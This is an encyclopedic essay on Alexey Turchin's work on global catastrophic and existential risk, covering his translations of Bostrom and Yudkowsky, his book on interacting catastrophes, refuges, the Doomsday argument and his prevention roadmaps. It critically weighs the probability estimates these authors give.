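# Alexey Turchin's work on global catastrophic risk and the Russian transhumanist movement

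## The Russian transhumanists and Turchin's translations, 2000 to 2008

Alexey Turchin (born 1973) is a Moscow writer, translator and futurist who studies how humanity could end. He studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, and in the late 2000s he began introducing Russian-speaking readers to the study of human extinction and of AI as a possible cause. He is not Peter Turchin, the historian of social cycles, or Valentin Turchin, the cyberneticist.

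A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously damage human life worldwide. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

Turchin came to these questions through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. This was a common route. In Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard and Torres describe the first wave of research on existential risk as resting on a transhumanist worldview. Transhumanists also have a practical reason to care about these risks, since anyone who hopes to live for centuries has a personal stake in what happens during that time.

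### The movement

The Russian Transhumanist Movement (Российское Трансгуманистическое Движение, RTD) traces its origin to Bessmertie.ru, a website that Dmitry Ryazanov created in late 2000. The name means "immortality", and the movement says it was the first Russian-language site devoted to that aim. In its current slogan, the RTD promises immortality and unlimited development for every person, and safety for civilisation. It claims more than 5,000 members and calls itself the most active transhumanist organisation in the world, though this is hard to verify. Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024), in *Transhumanism as the social movement*, group it with other transhumanist organisations, including the World Transhumanist Association and the cryonics company Alcor.

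Safety gets less room than immortality in the movement's list of projects. Of the fourteen active projects, only one is named for preventing catastrophes; others concern cryonics, "digital immortality", cyborgs and head transplants. The list dates from around 2020, so it is weak evidence about the 2000s, but it fits the way the RTD presents its people. The RTD describes Turchin as a writer, futurologist and researcher of global risks, and no one else's description on the page mentions risk. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile *Alexei Turchin* dates his activity in the Russian movement from 2007.

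Russian transhumanists were already publishing by then. Pride and Korotayev (2008) edited a 320-page collection, *Новые технологии и продолжение эволюции человека?* ("New technologies and the continuation of human evolution?"). The same year a Russian philosophy journal printed Pride and Medvedev's *Феномен NBIC-конвергенции* (2008), on the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Danila Medvedev sits on the RTD's coordinating council. The article starts from the observation that technologies have always developed together, with a breakthrough in one field feeding the next. Neither work is mainly about extinction. Russian readers today can read translated surveys such as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ* ("An overview of catastrophic AI risks"), but in 2007 there were few English originals to translate, and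 those were only a few years old.

### What Turchin translated

A biography published with Turchin's talk *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?* (2010) credits him with translating "many foreign Transhumanist works" into Russian, including works by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had therefore begun translating them by June 2010.

There is good evidence that Turchin translated Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. A Russian website on synergetics (the study of self-organising systems), named after the scientist Sergei Kurdyumov, hosts Bostrom's paper on existential risk as *Угрозы существованию человечества. Анализ сценариев вымирания*. The text ends with a credit to Alexey Valeryevich Turchin as translator.

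Less is recorded about Turchin's translations of Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California. The 2010 biography gives no titles. The texts are most likely the two essays that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, because those are on Turchin's subject, but it is uncertain when and where the Russian versions were first published. The Kurdyumov site has the second essay, on AI, but in English and with no translator named.

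### Bostrom's definition and classification

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) supplied the vocabulary. It sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

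Bostrom then divides the contents of that box into four:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that end in extinction. Nuclear war, an engineered plague and a badly programmed superintelligence all belong here.
- **Crunches** leave humanity alive but permanently unable to develop into something greater, for example because it has used up its resources or technological progress has stopped for good.
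- **Shrieks** are futures in which some form of "posthumanity" does arrive, but in a very narrow version of what was possible and desirable. A lasting worldwide tyranny is one case.
- **Whimpers** are slow. A posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, over a long time, until the things people value have all but disappeared.

Only the bangs match what most people mean by the end of the world. The other three categories are defined by the loss of a posthuman future, so they depend on the transhumanist premise. If humanity lived on for a million years in peace and good health, with roughly the bodies and minds it has now, that could count as a crunch on Bostrom's scheme. Someone who has never wanted a posthuman future may well see no catastrophe in it, and can accept everything Bostrom writes about bangs while rejecting much of the rest.

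Turchin had to find Russian words for Bostrom's terms. His title means "Threats to the existence of humanity", which avoids the adjective "existential". He translated "crunch" as *suzhenie* (narrowing) and "shriek" as *skrip* (creak). Where Bostrom writes of "memetic" consequences, Turchin kept the English word in brackets and added an explanation about ideas that copy themselves, presumably for readers who didn't know the term.

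One of Bostrom's notes bears on the RTD's double aim. He ordinarily treats the deaths of individuals and the death of the species as very different problems, but he says there that if a good posthuman future ought to include a large share of the people alive now, the current toll of about 150,000 deaths a day is part of a catastrophe already in progress. For a movement that began with a website called "Immortality", this was a way to hold both concerns at once. Bostrom himself leaned towards protecting the species. His rule of thumb was to maximise the chance of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He thought a million dollars could noticeably enlarge research on such risks but would make little difference if spent on world peace.

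### Yudkowsky on why people misjudge these risks

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, draws on experimental psychology to explain in part why, if the stakes are that high, so few people had worked on the problem. He starts from the premise that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if someone does, it will probably be by mistake.

The first source of mistakes is availability, the habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, subjects judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up found that such errors correlated with what newspapers reported, at 0.85 and 0.89 for the two newspapers examined. People on flood plains likewise tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that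 can occur. Yudkowsky reasonably infers that people will tend to put the probability of human extinction too low because nobody remembers one, although none of these experiments tested beliefs about extinction itself.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability. Of these, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and a second group estimated the chance of both that suspension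 and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher figure.

So a vivid, specific story of doom feels more likely than a vague one but is less likely. People also make the reverse error, which matters more for Turchin's subject, of underestimating the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of striking, the chance of escaping all seven is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, so the chance that at least one strikes is about 52%. Extinction has this structure because any one of several causes would be enough, including causes nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky admits that this makes for a dull prophecy, but it is a good reason to draw up a complete list of risks before focusing on any one of them.

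Scope neglect is a failure to respond to size. Researchers told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would accept to pay for nets. The groups differed only in the number of birds at stake:

| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

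A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount people offered by a tenth. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and base their offer on how that image makes them feel, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. A rival explanation is that people have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it in response to any such question. People are only a little more sensitive to scale when human lives are at risk. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, they would pay four times as much when the risk of death was 600 times as large.

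The bird study calls for caution because each person saw one number, with nothing to compare it with, and the money was hypothetical. Yudkowsky also presented the whole field as settled science. According to *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, many experiments on cognitive bias had failed to reproduce by 2018, though some that bear on AI risk held up well. More direct evidence has begun to appear. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) found that people do poorly at dividing resources among several threats when the goal is for humanity to survive all of them.

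Yudkowsky warns that people who learn the names of the biases and then spot them only in their opponents become harder to correct, and would have been better off not learning them.

### Yudkowsky on AI

The companion essay, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", drew on much less existing research. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject as of January 2006, so he argued from his own analysis.

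Yudkowsky held that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He thought the field had a reputation for broken promises because people easily come to believe they know what an AI design will do. Most observers blamed the difficulty of AI, but making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, and astronomers have no record of promising stars and failing to deliver. People misjudge AI partly because they predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position, which works on other humans and little else. In one experiment, subjects who heard stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth retold them as if it could attend to only one thing at a time.

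From this he sketched a path to disaster in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works, yet believe the result will be friendly. He wrote that ignorance alone is not fatal if the builders know they are ignorant. Part of the essay has aged badly. Yudkowsky compared early faith in neural networks trained by backpropagation (a method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors) to alchemy, but networks trained this way now underlie the leading AI systems. His sketch has held up rather well, though, since those systems work and their makers understand only part of how.

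Yudkowsky sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy needs everybody, so a single defector can ruin it. A permanent worldwide halt to some technology usually requires this. A *majoritarian* strategy, such as a law penalising researchers whose AIs cause damage, needs most of a large group, such as voters or governments, and winning that support takes decades. A *local* strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money. Raising a hundred million dollars is difficult, but far easier than changing world politics.

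On this account, which strategy can succeed depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. Majority action is enough if the friendly AIs can hold off a few bad ones and the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone. Yudkowsky thought a *first-mover effect* more likely, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence, such as the point at which it can keep improving itself. His precedent was *Homo sapiens*, which differs only slightly from the chimpanzee but crossed the threshold a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. A local strategy can then work in principle, because someone has to build a Friendly AI (one whose goals stay good for humans even as it becomes far more capable than they are) only once. But they have to succeed on the first try, before anyone else finishes a careless version. In the worst case, any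 one AI could destroy humanity and no friendly AI could stop people from building more. Only unanimity would help then, and Yudkowsky compared this situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

Yudkowsky presented his prediction that intelligence would jump as an opinion he had not proved, and he declined to put narrow bounds on it. He argued that wrongly assuming slow progress would be the worse error, because a plan based on that assumption fails completely if there is a jump, while technical work done to prepare for a jump remains useful if progress is slow. This seems right about technical work but is less convincing about politics. By Yudkowsky's own account, a majoritarian strategy needs decades, so people who put it off until they know that progress is slow may start too late.

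## The book "Structure of the Global Catastrophe", 2008 to 2010

By 2008 Turchin was writing his own survey, *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008), subtitled "Risks of human extinction in the XXI century", which ran to 390 pages in its English draft. He announced it that September on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation (2008), an American non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. He wrote that he wanted to investigate how different catastrophes could interact in time, because all of them could happen in the twenty-first century. He was more interested in what happens when several disasters are under way at once than in sorting them by how much they destroy, as Bostrom had done.

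The book grew out of Turchin's translations. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile of him, *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, lists his Russian translations of both of Yudkowsky's 2006 essays, along with two texts on estimating the chance of doom by indirect reasoning.

### Publication

The Russian Transhumanist Movement sponsored the book, which became volume 2 of the series "Dialogues about the Future". Bostrom wrote a short foreword, which the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, lists as *Parenthetical Word* (2008). That title is probably a mistranslation of the Russian phrase *vvodnoe slovo*, which can mean an introductory word but is also the grammatical term for a parenthetical word such as "however".

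The series editors were I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd. "Prajd" is one way to transliterate Прайд, the surname of Valeria Pride, an RTD organiser who co-edited the 2008 collection on technology and human evolution. V. Prajd is very probably her, since her movement paid for the book. One of the institute's entries for Bostrom's foreword has "Valery", a man's name in Russian, but that looks like a mistake.

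The institute also dates the English paperback, from the self-publishing company Lulu, to 2008, which is doubtful. On 10 September 2008 Turchin was asking for a native speaker's help with a machine translation he had made of the Russian text and corrected as far as page 27. He had put an English text on the document-sharing site Scribd by late October, so 2008 is a reasonable date for an online version. The institute uses the same Amazon link for the paperback and for Bostrom's foreword, which it elsewhere places in an "online book", so it has probably given the paperback the online version's date. The Moscow publisher URSS published a Russian edition in 2010. Turchin later said that his attempts at an English translation hadn't worked well, and he began turning the contents into articles instead.

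### How catastrophes combine

In a multifactor scenario, several risks combine to cause a catastrophe that might not have resulted from any one of them alone. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would be a single-cause scenario. Turchin sketched a multifactor scenario in his September post, a month after Russia's war with Georgia had revived talk of a new cold war.

Turchin thought that a nuclear war would leave survivors in most realistic cases, so he worried more about the nuclear arms race. He expected Russia's decaying nuclear forces to reach their low point around 2010, just as American cruise missiles and missile defences made it possible to strike first without retaliation. A state that couldn't count on its missiles getting through might turn to a weapon that needs no delivery, such as an enormous bomb encased in cobalt and buried on its own territory, which would poison the whole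 world if anyone attacked. This is the "doomsday machine" of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. It would be meant as a deterrent, but it could go off by accident, or terrorists could get hold of one and make demands. If a rival group with its own machine made the opposite demand, nobody could satisfy both.

Only the last step in this chain would kill everyone, but it would be very unlikely without the earlier ones. Turchin called such worst cases improbable, and no first strike took place in 2010. Still, the mechanism was not far-fetched. In 2018 Russia presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as its answer to American missile defence. These weapons are meant to evade missile defences and fall far short of being able to kill everyone.

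Some arithmetic, which is an illustration and not Turchin's own, helps to separate two things that "combination" can mean. Suppose ten independent risks each have a 5% chance of ending humanity within a century. As with Yudkowsky's many unlikely dangers, the chance that at least one strikes is far higher than the chance of any single one:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

This total requires no interaction between the risks.

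Links between the risks can lower or raise the chance of extinction. If all ten have the same cause, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance falls to 5%. If no two can happen in the same century, it rises to 50%. These are the lowest and highest possible totals as long as each risk stays at 5%.

Interaction between disasters adds far more risk when no single disaster is fatal. Suppose humanity could survive any one of ten shocks, again at 5% each, but not two in the same century. If the shocks are independent, the chance of two or more is about 9%. If instead a first shock damages hospitals, harvests and governments so badly that a second follows half the time, the chance of at least one is still 40%, but the chance of two or more rises to 20%. An analyst who studied the ten separately would find none of them fatal, which is the best reason for writing a book like Turchin's.

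Nobody knows the real figures for the links. Some links protect people, as when an economic collapse closes a weapons laboratory. Turchin once drew a causal map of all the global risks, but it had too many connections to read, and he came to prefer maps with fewer than ten elements. More recent work has the same difficulty. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 study covering AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets, used a simplified economic model and left the modelling of deaths to later research.

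### Refuges

In October 2008 Turchin posted a long extract from the book, about refuges and bunkers, on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. It shows how he worked, taking a remedy that sounds sensible and testing it against one threat after another.

People in a refuge must be able to have children, teach them the basic trades and resettle the surface afterwards, and the more polluted the surface, the more technology they will need. Turchin put the minimum at about a thousand people. They would have to be inside before the catastrophe, and he doubted that a thousand healthy, capable people would sit underground "just in case", so he suggested paying them to live there in shifts. The experiments he could cite were very small. In Mars-500, then about to begin in Russia, six people were to spend 500 days sealed off with their own supplies. Biosphere 2, an American attempt to keep people under a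 sealed dome in the desert for two years, had partly failed when microorganisms used up the oxygen. Antarctic expeditions had also shown how people in small closed groups come to hate one another.

A very large bunker could go on developing technology, but its people would then face the same dangers that civilisation faced outside, including terrorists, leaks, nanorobots and AI. In a small bunker, people would probably lose skills over the generations. Turchin thought that people might eventually become unnecessary in a refuge equipped with AI, nanorobots and biotechnology, and that a purely computer civilisation might arise there. He also considered automated bunkers in which robots raise children from frozen embryos after hundreds or thousands of years. He questioned what these children would take themselves to be, since a child brought up by wolves takes itself for a wolf.

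Turchin reckoned that a bunker more than a kilometre deep would need huge cooling plants on the surface, as South African gold mines do, because rock gets hotter by about 30°C with each kilometre of depth. These plants would reveal the bunker's position. Its reactors would last perhaps 30 to 50 years. A nuclear submarine can get water and cooling from the sea, but it can stay out for a year at best. Planners may also prepare for the wrong disaster. In the 1930s the Soviet Union built many shelters against gas, and heavy bombs made them useless.

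Building more bunkers helps less than one might hope. Turchin argued that the number of bunkers and each one's probability of contamination determine how long humanity can last. That is roughly right, but the probability matters more. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each of 20 isolated bunkers has a 5% chance of failing in any year. The last will fail after about 70 years on average. Building 20 more adds only about 13 years, while halving the yearly risk of failure doubles the time. The bunkers also would not really be independent. Trade could spread infection between them, but without it each would decline faster. Survivors might fight over what is left outside, and an enemy who knew the locations could destroy a small number of bunkers one by one.

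Turchin concluded that a bunker able to operate autonomously for about 30 years could be built with the technology of the day, but would cost billions of dollars and take a decade to build. He didn't dismiss refuges, but he thought the difficulties greatly reduced their usefulness. His reasoning is almost entirely qualitative. He listed some twenty difficulties but seldom said which would matter most, so a reader with a fixed budget wouldn't learn which to fix first.

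### Kononov's indestructible civilisation

Alexander Kononov, an engineer at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Systems Analysis, proposed a more ambitious answer in *The problem of mankind indestructibility in disastrously unpredictable environment*, apparently written in 2007. His list of threats ranges from supervolcanoes, solar flares and weapons of mass destruction to the destruction of the galaxy and the universe. He concluded that people could never guard against each threat separately and that spreading out would be more reliable than building shelters or arks, so civilisation had to stop depending on any one place.

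He imagined this happening in stages. Building self-sufficient colonies across the solar system might take about 1,000 years. Dangerous industry would move off the Earth, which would become a place for holidays and retirement. Settling at a safe distance from the Sun would take tens of thousands of years. After that, people would need technologies nobody can now foresee, perhaps to move to other universes or make new ones.

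The obvious weakness of Kononov's plan is its timetable. Turchin expected the decisive dangers within a century, and Kononov's first stage takes ten centuries. Kononov hoped that peaceful, purposeful work would go much faster, but he said little about the technologies that worried Turchin most. His example of a danger from new technology was computer security, and his list doesn't include AI. The two also differ over contact between settlements. Kononov wanted the colonies to remain united so that they could evacuate one another, whereas Turchin's analysis of bunkers suggests that whatever carries evacuees can also carry an infection. Both did want unity on Earth. Turchin wrote that a united humanity would have a chance against global risks, and that one divided into competing military camps was almost doomed.

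Kononov called indestructibility the "central supertask" of civilisation. He argued that longer life and the fight against disease, hunger and poverty would largely lose their meaning if people neglected this task. That put longer life, the Russian transhumanists' favourite cause, in second place. His claim is too strong, because feeding a hungry person does that person good even if humanity dies out a thousand years later. Kononov saw that rulers could use his idea to justify sacrificing the living for the future, so he proposed that families keep a permanent digital memory of every individual as a defence. This might make people feel more responsible towards one another, but a government could still sacrifice the people it remembered.

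His "Ethical Filter Law" holds that only civilisations with high ethical standards can survive long enough to spread between planets, since the others will destroy themselves with their own weapons. A unified tyranny might also survive, because it has no internal enemies to fight. Kononov replied that tyrannies stifle the invention they would need. His evidence was the record of human regimes, which is a small sample for a law about all civilisations.

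Turchin had complained that language and cultural isolation kept Russian researchers unknown in the West, and Kononov's experience on LessWrong, the English-language forum Yudkowsky founded, lends some support to that complaint. A moderator removed his essay, calling it "insane" and objecting to an advertising script on the page. Another thought the essay worthless in its current form but not outstandingly insane, and favoured restoring it without the advertisement. A Russian-speaking member advised Kononov to write directly in good English and stop translating from "pseudosciencey Russian". Kononov replied that his ideas were popular in some scientific circles in Russia. He removed the advertisement and the moderators restored the page, but nobody in the exchange discussed whether space settlement would make humanity safer.

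### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument estimates the chance of extinction without reference to particular dangers. Turchin translated Bostrom's primer on it into Russian.

If an urn is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number 7, you should be almost certain that it holds ten, because you would be very unlikely to draw such a low number from a million. In the argument, your place in the order of human births corresponds to the number on the ball. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Humanity might end soon, after 200 billion births, or last for 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, your birth rank is a thousand times more probable in the short future. Someone who initially gave the short future a 5% chance should raise that to about 98%.

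Most people who meet this argument feel sure it is wrong but disagree about why. One reply is that you were more likely to exist if there are a great many people, which favours the long future by a factor of a thousand and exactly cancels the shift. But the same reasoning would also favour any theory that fills the universe with more observers, before anybody had looked for evidence. Another reply is that it isn't clear who should be counted, and the result changes if the count includes early hominids or the posthumans that transhumanists hope for.

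Turchin made a different argument about observers in *Why antropic principle stops to defend us* (2008). He started from a paper by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. If some kind of catastrophe would have prevented humans from evolving, humans will never find one in their own past, however common such catastrophes are. Their absence from the record is therefore poor evidence of safety. Turchin reasoned that because intelligent life is very rare, the Earth may always have been close to instability and survived by luck. Some natural catastrophes could be long overdue, and a small human disturbance might trigger one.

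A catastrophe can be "overdue" where pressure builds up, as in a volcano, but a long run of luck with purely random events doesn't make the next one more likely. In "How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?", which Turchin also translated, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if disasters regularly sterilised planets, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early. From the Earth's fairly late formation, they calculated that such disasters strike from outside less than once in a billion years. This limit doesn't cover disasters that people trigger, so it doesn't contradict Turchin's claim about fragility.

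It is harder to tell whether the claim is true. In a discussion of *A pin and a balloon*, a later version of the argument, one commenter objected that civilisations may be rare because life hardly ever begins, which would leave less reason to think that the Earth has escaped a long series of disasters. The reply was that a modest effect would be enough, such as one that cut the planet's life expectancy from billions of years to hundreds of millions. Such a planet would also be about ten times as fragile when people do something new to it.

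### What a complete list is worth

Evropa had already published a shorter version of Turchin's book in 2008, as a 320-page paperback titled *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World"). The publisher chose that title. Turchin had called it "Gnoseology of Catastrophes", gnoseology being the theory of knowledge, and said its main idea was that being unable to predict the future amounts to the end of the world. Taken literally, this is false, since people have never been able to predict the future and have survived. It is more plausible as a claim about powerful technology, because once a single mistake can kill everyone, not knowing which mistakes are possible is itself dangerous.

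In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, a later post, Turchin said he liked exhaustive lists and told a story to show their value. In 2008 he had taken the manuscript of the larger book to a friend, a geologist named Aranovich, for review. They discussed Stevenson's probe, a proposal to send instruments towards the Earth's core inside a huge mass of molten iron. Ćirković had warned that the channel it left might let gas escape from the core and kill all life. Aranovich said his own group had designed something better, a ten-tonne probe that would melt its way down by nuclear heat and cover 1,000 kilometres in a month. Turchin asked whether anyone had analysed its safety. No one had, but there was also no money to build it. Turchin was struck by how easily he had learned of a possible cause of extinction from a friend with no interest in the subject, and he wondered how many other such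 risks scientists in other fields knew about.

A wide survey of risks can turn up things that a specialist in two or three familiar ones will miss, but it also brings in a lot of weak material. The Russian work that Turchin recommended to Lifeboat Foundation readers included A. V. Karnaukhov's theory that water vapour and methane would drive runaway warming, with devastating effects possible from the 2020s and tens of degrees of warming by the end of the century. Turchin wrote that climate researchers often missed the effect of water vapour, which had been a standard part of climate models since the 1960s. The world has warmed by about one and a half degrees since pre-industrial times, which is serious but does not resemble the early stages of the warming Karnaukhov predicted. Turchin also passed on E. M. Drobyshevski's idea that Jupiter's moon Callisto could explode because hydrogen and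 oxygen had built up in its ice, showering the Earth with comets and causing a "nuclear winter" of 60 years. Drobyshevski wanted to send a mission to investigate, and Turchin warned him that, if he was right, drilling into the ice might set off the explosion.

Turchin himself contributed the idea that giant planets could be ignited. In a November 2008 essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, he noted that Jupiter and Saturn contain dense fusion fuel that has never burned, including deuterium, and argued that a big enough bomb might start a self-sustaining reaction. He said the essay wasn't a scientific article, and concluded that the possibility "could not be ruled out". But only about one hydrogen atom in 40,000 on Jupiter is deuterium, and an object needs roughly thirteen times Jupiter's mass before it burns deuterium on its own. These facts don't quite refute him, because an artificial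 explosion differs from natural burning, but they leave very little reason to worry.

Turchin acknowledged that he couldn't prove the Russian theories were valid and said he wanted other scientists to check them. When speculative risks are listed alongside nuclear war, readers can mistake "not ruled out" for a probability. If ten far-fetched risks are each given a cautious-sounding 1%, the combined chance of catastrophe is nearly 10%, even if the true probability of each is less than one in a million. Turchin later called the probabilities on his 2015 map of extinction risks "more or less arbitrary", chosen to show that the danger was high and growing.

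Better-known estimates in the field often have shaky origins too. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard, and assesses the methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness to policymakers and accessibility to researchers with limited resources. A list like Turchin's does well on accessibility, since one person with a library can compile it, but badly on rigour. It works best as a set of questions for specialists, who can then rule out most of the items. Turchin later went some way towards sorting the risks himself. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, a later paper he wrote with David Denkenberger, uses a colour scale on which AI is red, nuclear war orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

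## Life extension and the roadmaps of risk, 2011 to 2018

Turchin has worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation since 2010, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*. This Moscow organisation, headed by Mikhail Batin, promotes research against ageing. By 2018 Turchin was one of its vice presidents.

He and Batin combined their subjects in a book for general readers, *Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe* (Batin and Turchin, 2012). They argued that rapid technological progress leaves humanity to choose between those two outcomes, that the choice may come this century, and that every person shares responsibility for it. The publisher's catalogue dates the book to 2012, so the date of 2013 that sometimes appears is probably a mistake.

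In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) explained the connection between life extension and catastrophic risk through the transhumanist view that nanotechnology, biotechnology and strong AI will mature this century and make both radical life extension and human extinction possible. Transhumanists also have a large personal stake in preventing extinction. If the chance of extinction stayed at 50% per century, a figure Turchin often cited, an ageless person would have about one chance in a thousand of living another thousand years.

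Immortality and catastrophe may be the only two outcomes if technology keeps accelerating, but Turchin also listed other models of the future, including slow linear change and a collapse of production and population in the middle of the century. In either case, people might go on ageing and dying much as they do now. Extending life and preventing catastrophe can also conflict. A ban on risky biotechnology might prevent an engineered plague but also delay a treatment for ageing, which matters a great deal to people who are already old.

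Others besides Batin and Turchin also linked these concerns. The anthropologist Alaina Lemon, praising Anya Bernstein's ethnography of Russian immortalists, wrote that it connects their efforts to escape death with wider anxieties about extinction.

### The prevention roadmap

In the mid-2010s Turchin presented much of his work in one-page charts. He said in *A map typology of human extinction risks* that roadmaps attracted more interest than plain text with mostly the same content. One of these charts, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2014), lists plans from best to worst down the page and shows time across it. He considered around 100 ideas for the chart and kept revising it until 2017.

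Turchin took the "Plan A, Plan B" model from fields such as nuclear safety engineering, where a backup starts when the main plan fails. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, Plan C is to leave traces of humanity, and Plan D is to rely on improbable ideas. People have to prepare all four at the same time, because backups such as bunkers must be built before the disaster.

In the 2015 version, Plan A had five approaches that could run in parallel. *International control* would begin with scientific research and treaties and lead to a "super-UN" with the power to stop dangerous projects. *Decentralised monitoring* would spread the work among citizens, whistle-blowers, professional bodies and local authorities. The science fiction writer David Brin had proposed something similar in his "transparent society", where everybody can watch everybody else. The third approach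 was *Friendly AI*, which would prevent the other risks once it existed. The fourth was greater *resilience*, through measures such as food reserves and safer critical systems, and the fifth was *space colonisation*.

Turchin gave each plan a chance of success, meaning the chance that it would prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe if nobody carried out any other plan:

| Plan | Approach | Earlier forms | Later forms | Chance (2015) |
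|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | International control | Bans, inspections, a "super-UN" | Shields against asteroids, germs and nanorobots | 10% |
| A | Decentralised monitoring | Whistle-blowers, prizes for finding risks | Worldwide control by citizens | 10% |
| A | Friendly AI | Safety theory, slowing other AI projects | A protective superintelligence | 10% |
| A | Resilience | Food reserves, safer systems | Tougher human bodies | 1% |
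| A | Space colonisation | Space stations, the Moon and Mars | Travel between stars | 1% |
| B | Shelters | Bunkers, islands, submarines | Refuges built with nanotechnology | 1% |
| C | Traces | Durable disks, time capsules | Tiny robots carrying data through space | 0.001% |
| D | Improbable ideas | Messages to aliens | Control of the simulation, if we live in one | 0.001% |

These figures are guesses, but they don't support the reduction in risk Turchin hoped for. He cited estimates of about 50% for a global catastrophe by 2100 and hoped the most effective plan would cut that by a factor of ten, to 5%. If all the plans in the table were carried out and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be about 29%, which would reduce a 50% risk to about 35%. To reach 5%, the plans would have to reinforce one another a great deal. Turchin did expect some of this,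 with international control providing protection until strong AI was developed and AI providing it afterwards.

Each plan has the same stages. People first identify the risks, then raise money and support. They next adopt measures that use existing technology, such as bans and video surveillance, which Turchin dated to 2025–2050. More powerful measures follow in 2050–2100 and bring new dangers. The final stage is "indestructibility", a term he took from Kononov, in which the chance of a global catastrophe is almost zero. This sequence is why a crude measure can be worth more than a sophisticated one. The crude measure costs less, is more likely to happen, and protects people for longer because it starts sooner.

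Turchin also listed "bad plans", which would make a catastrophe more likely. They include reducing the population, causing a small disaster to stop progress, giving up technology, and suppressing research on extinction. He also wrote "bad plan?" next to two versions of Plan A, one in which somebody takes over the world and one in which people build AI soon to get through the dangerous period quickly.

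He later moved resilience and space colonisation from Plan A to Plan B. This was an improvement, because a colony on Mars may let some people survive a catastrophe on Earth but cannot prevent one.

### An asteroid under Plans A, B and C

Under Plan A, astronomers would find the asteroid years ahead and governments would push it off course. The United States already runs a search for such objects. Turchin listed an "anti-asteroid shield" among the high-technology measures of the second half of the century, but NASA demonstrated part of it in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. A full defence would also need enough warning and a way to move much bigger objects.

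If the asteroid was not stopped, Plan B would rely on people in bunkers, on remote islands and in submarines, with enough food to outlast a period of darkened skies. Turchin thought refuges could help with medium-sized impacts. One difficulty he had raised in 2008 was that healthy people won't sit underground "just in case", but they would have a good reason to do so if the asteroid was seen in advance and the date of impact was known.

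Plan C was to leave a message in case nobody survived. Turchin's preferred version was to bury engraved metal disks and frozen DNA near the Moon's poles, with beacons on the surface built to last tens of millions of years. A later civilisation on Earth, if one arose, might find the disks and DNA and revive humans. The plan would not improve the survival chances of anyone alive today, and Turchin called its prospects almost symbolic.

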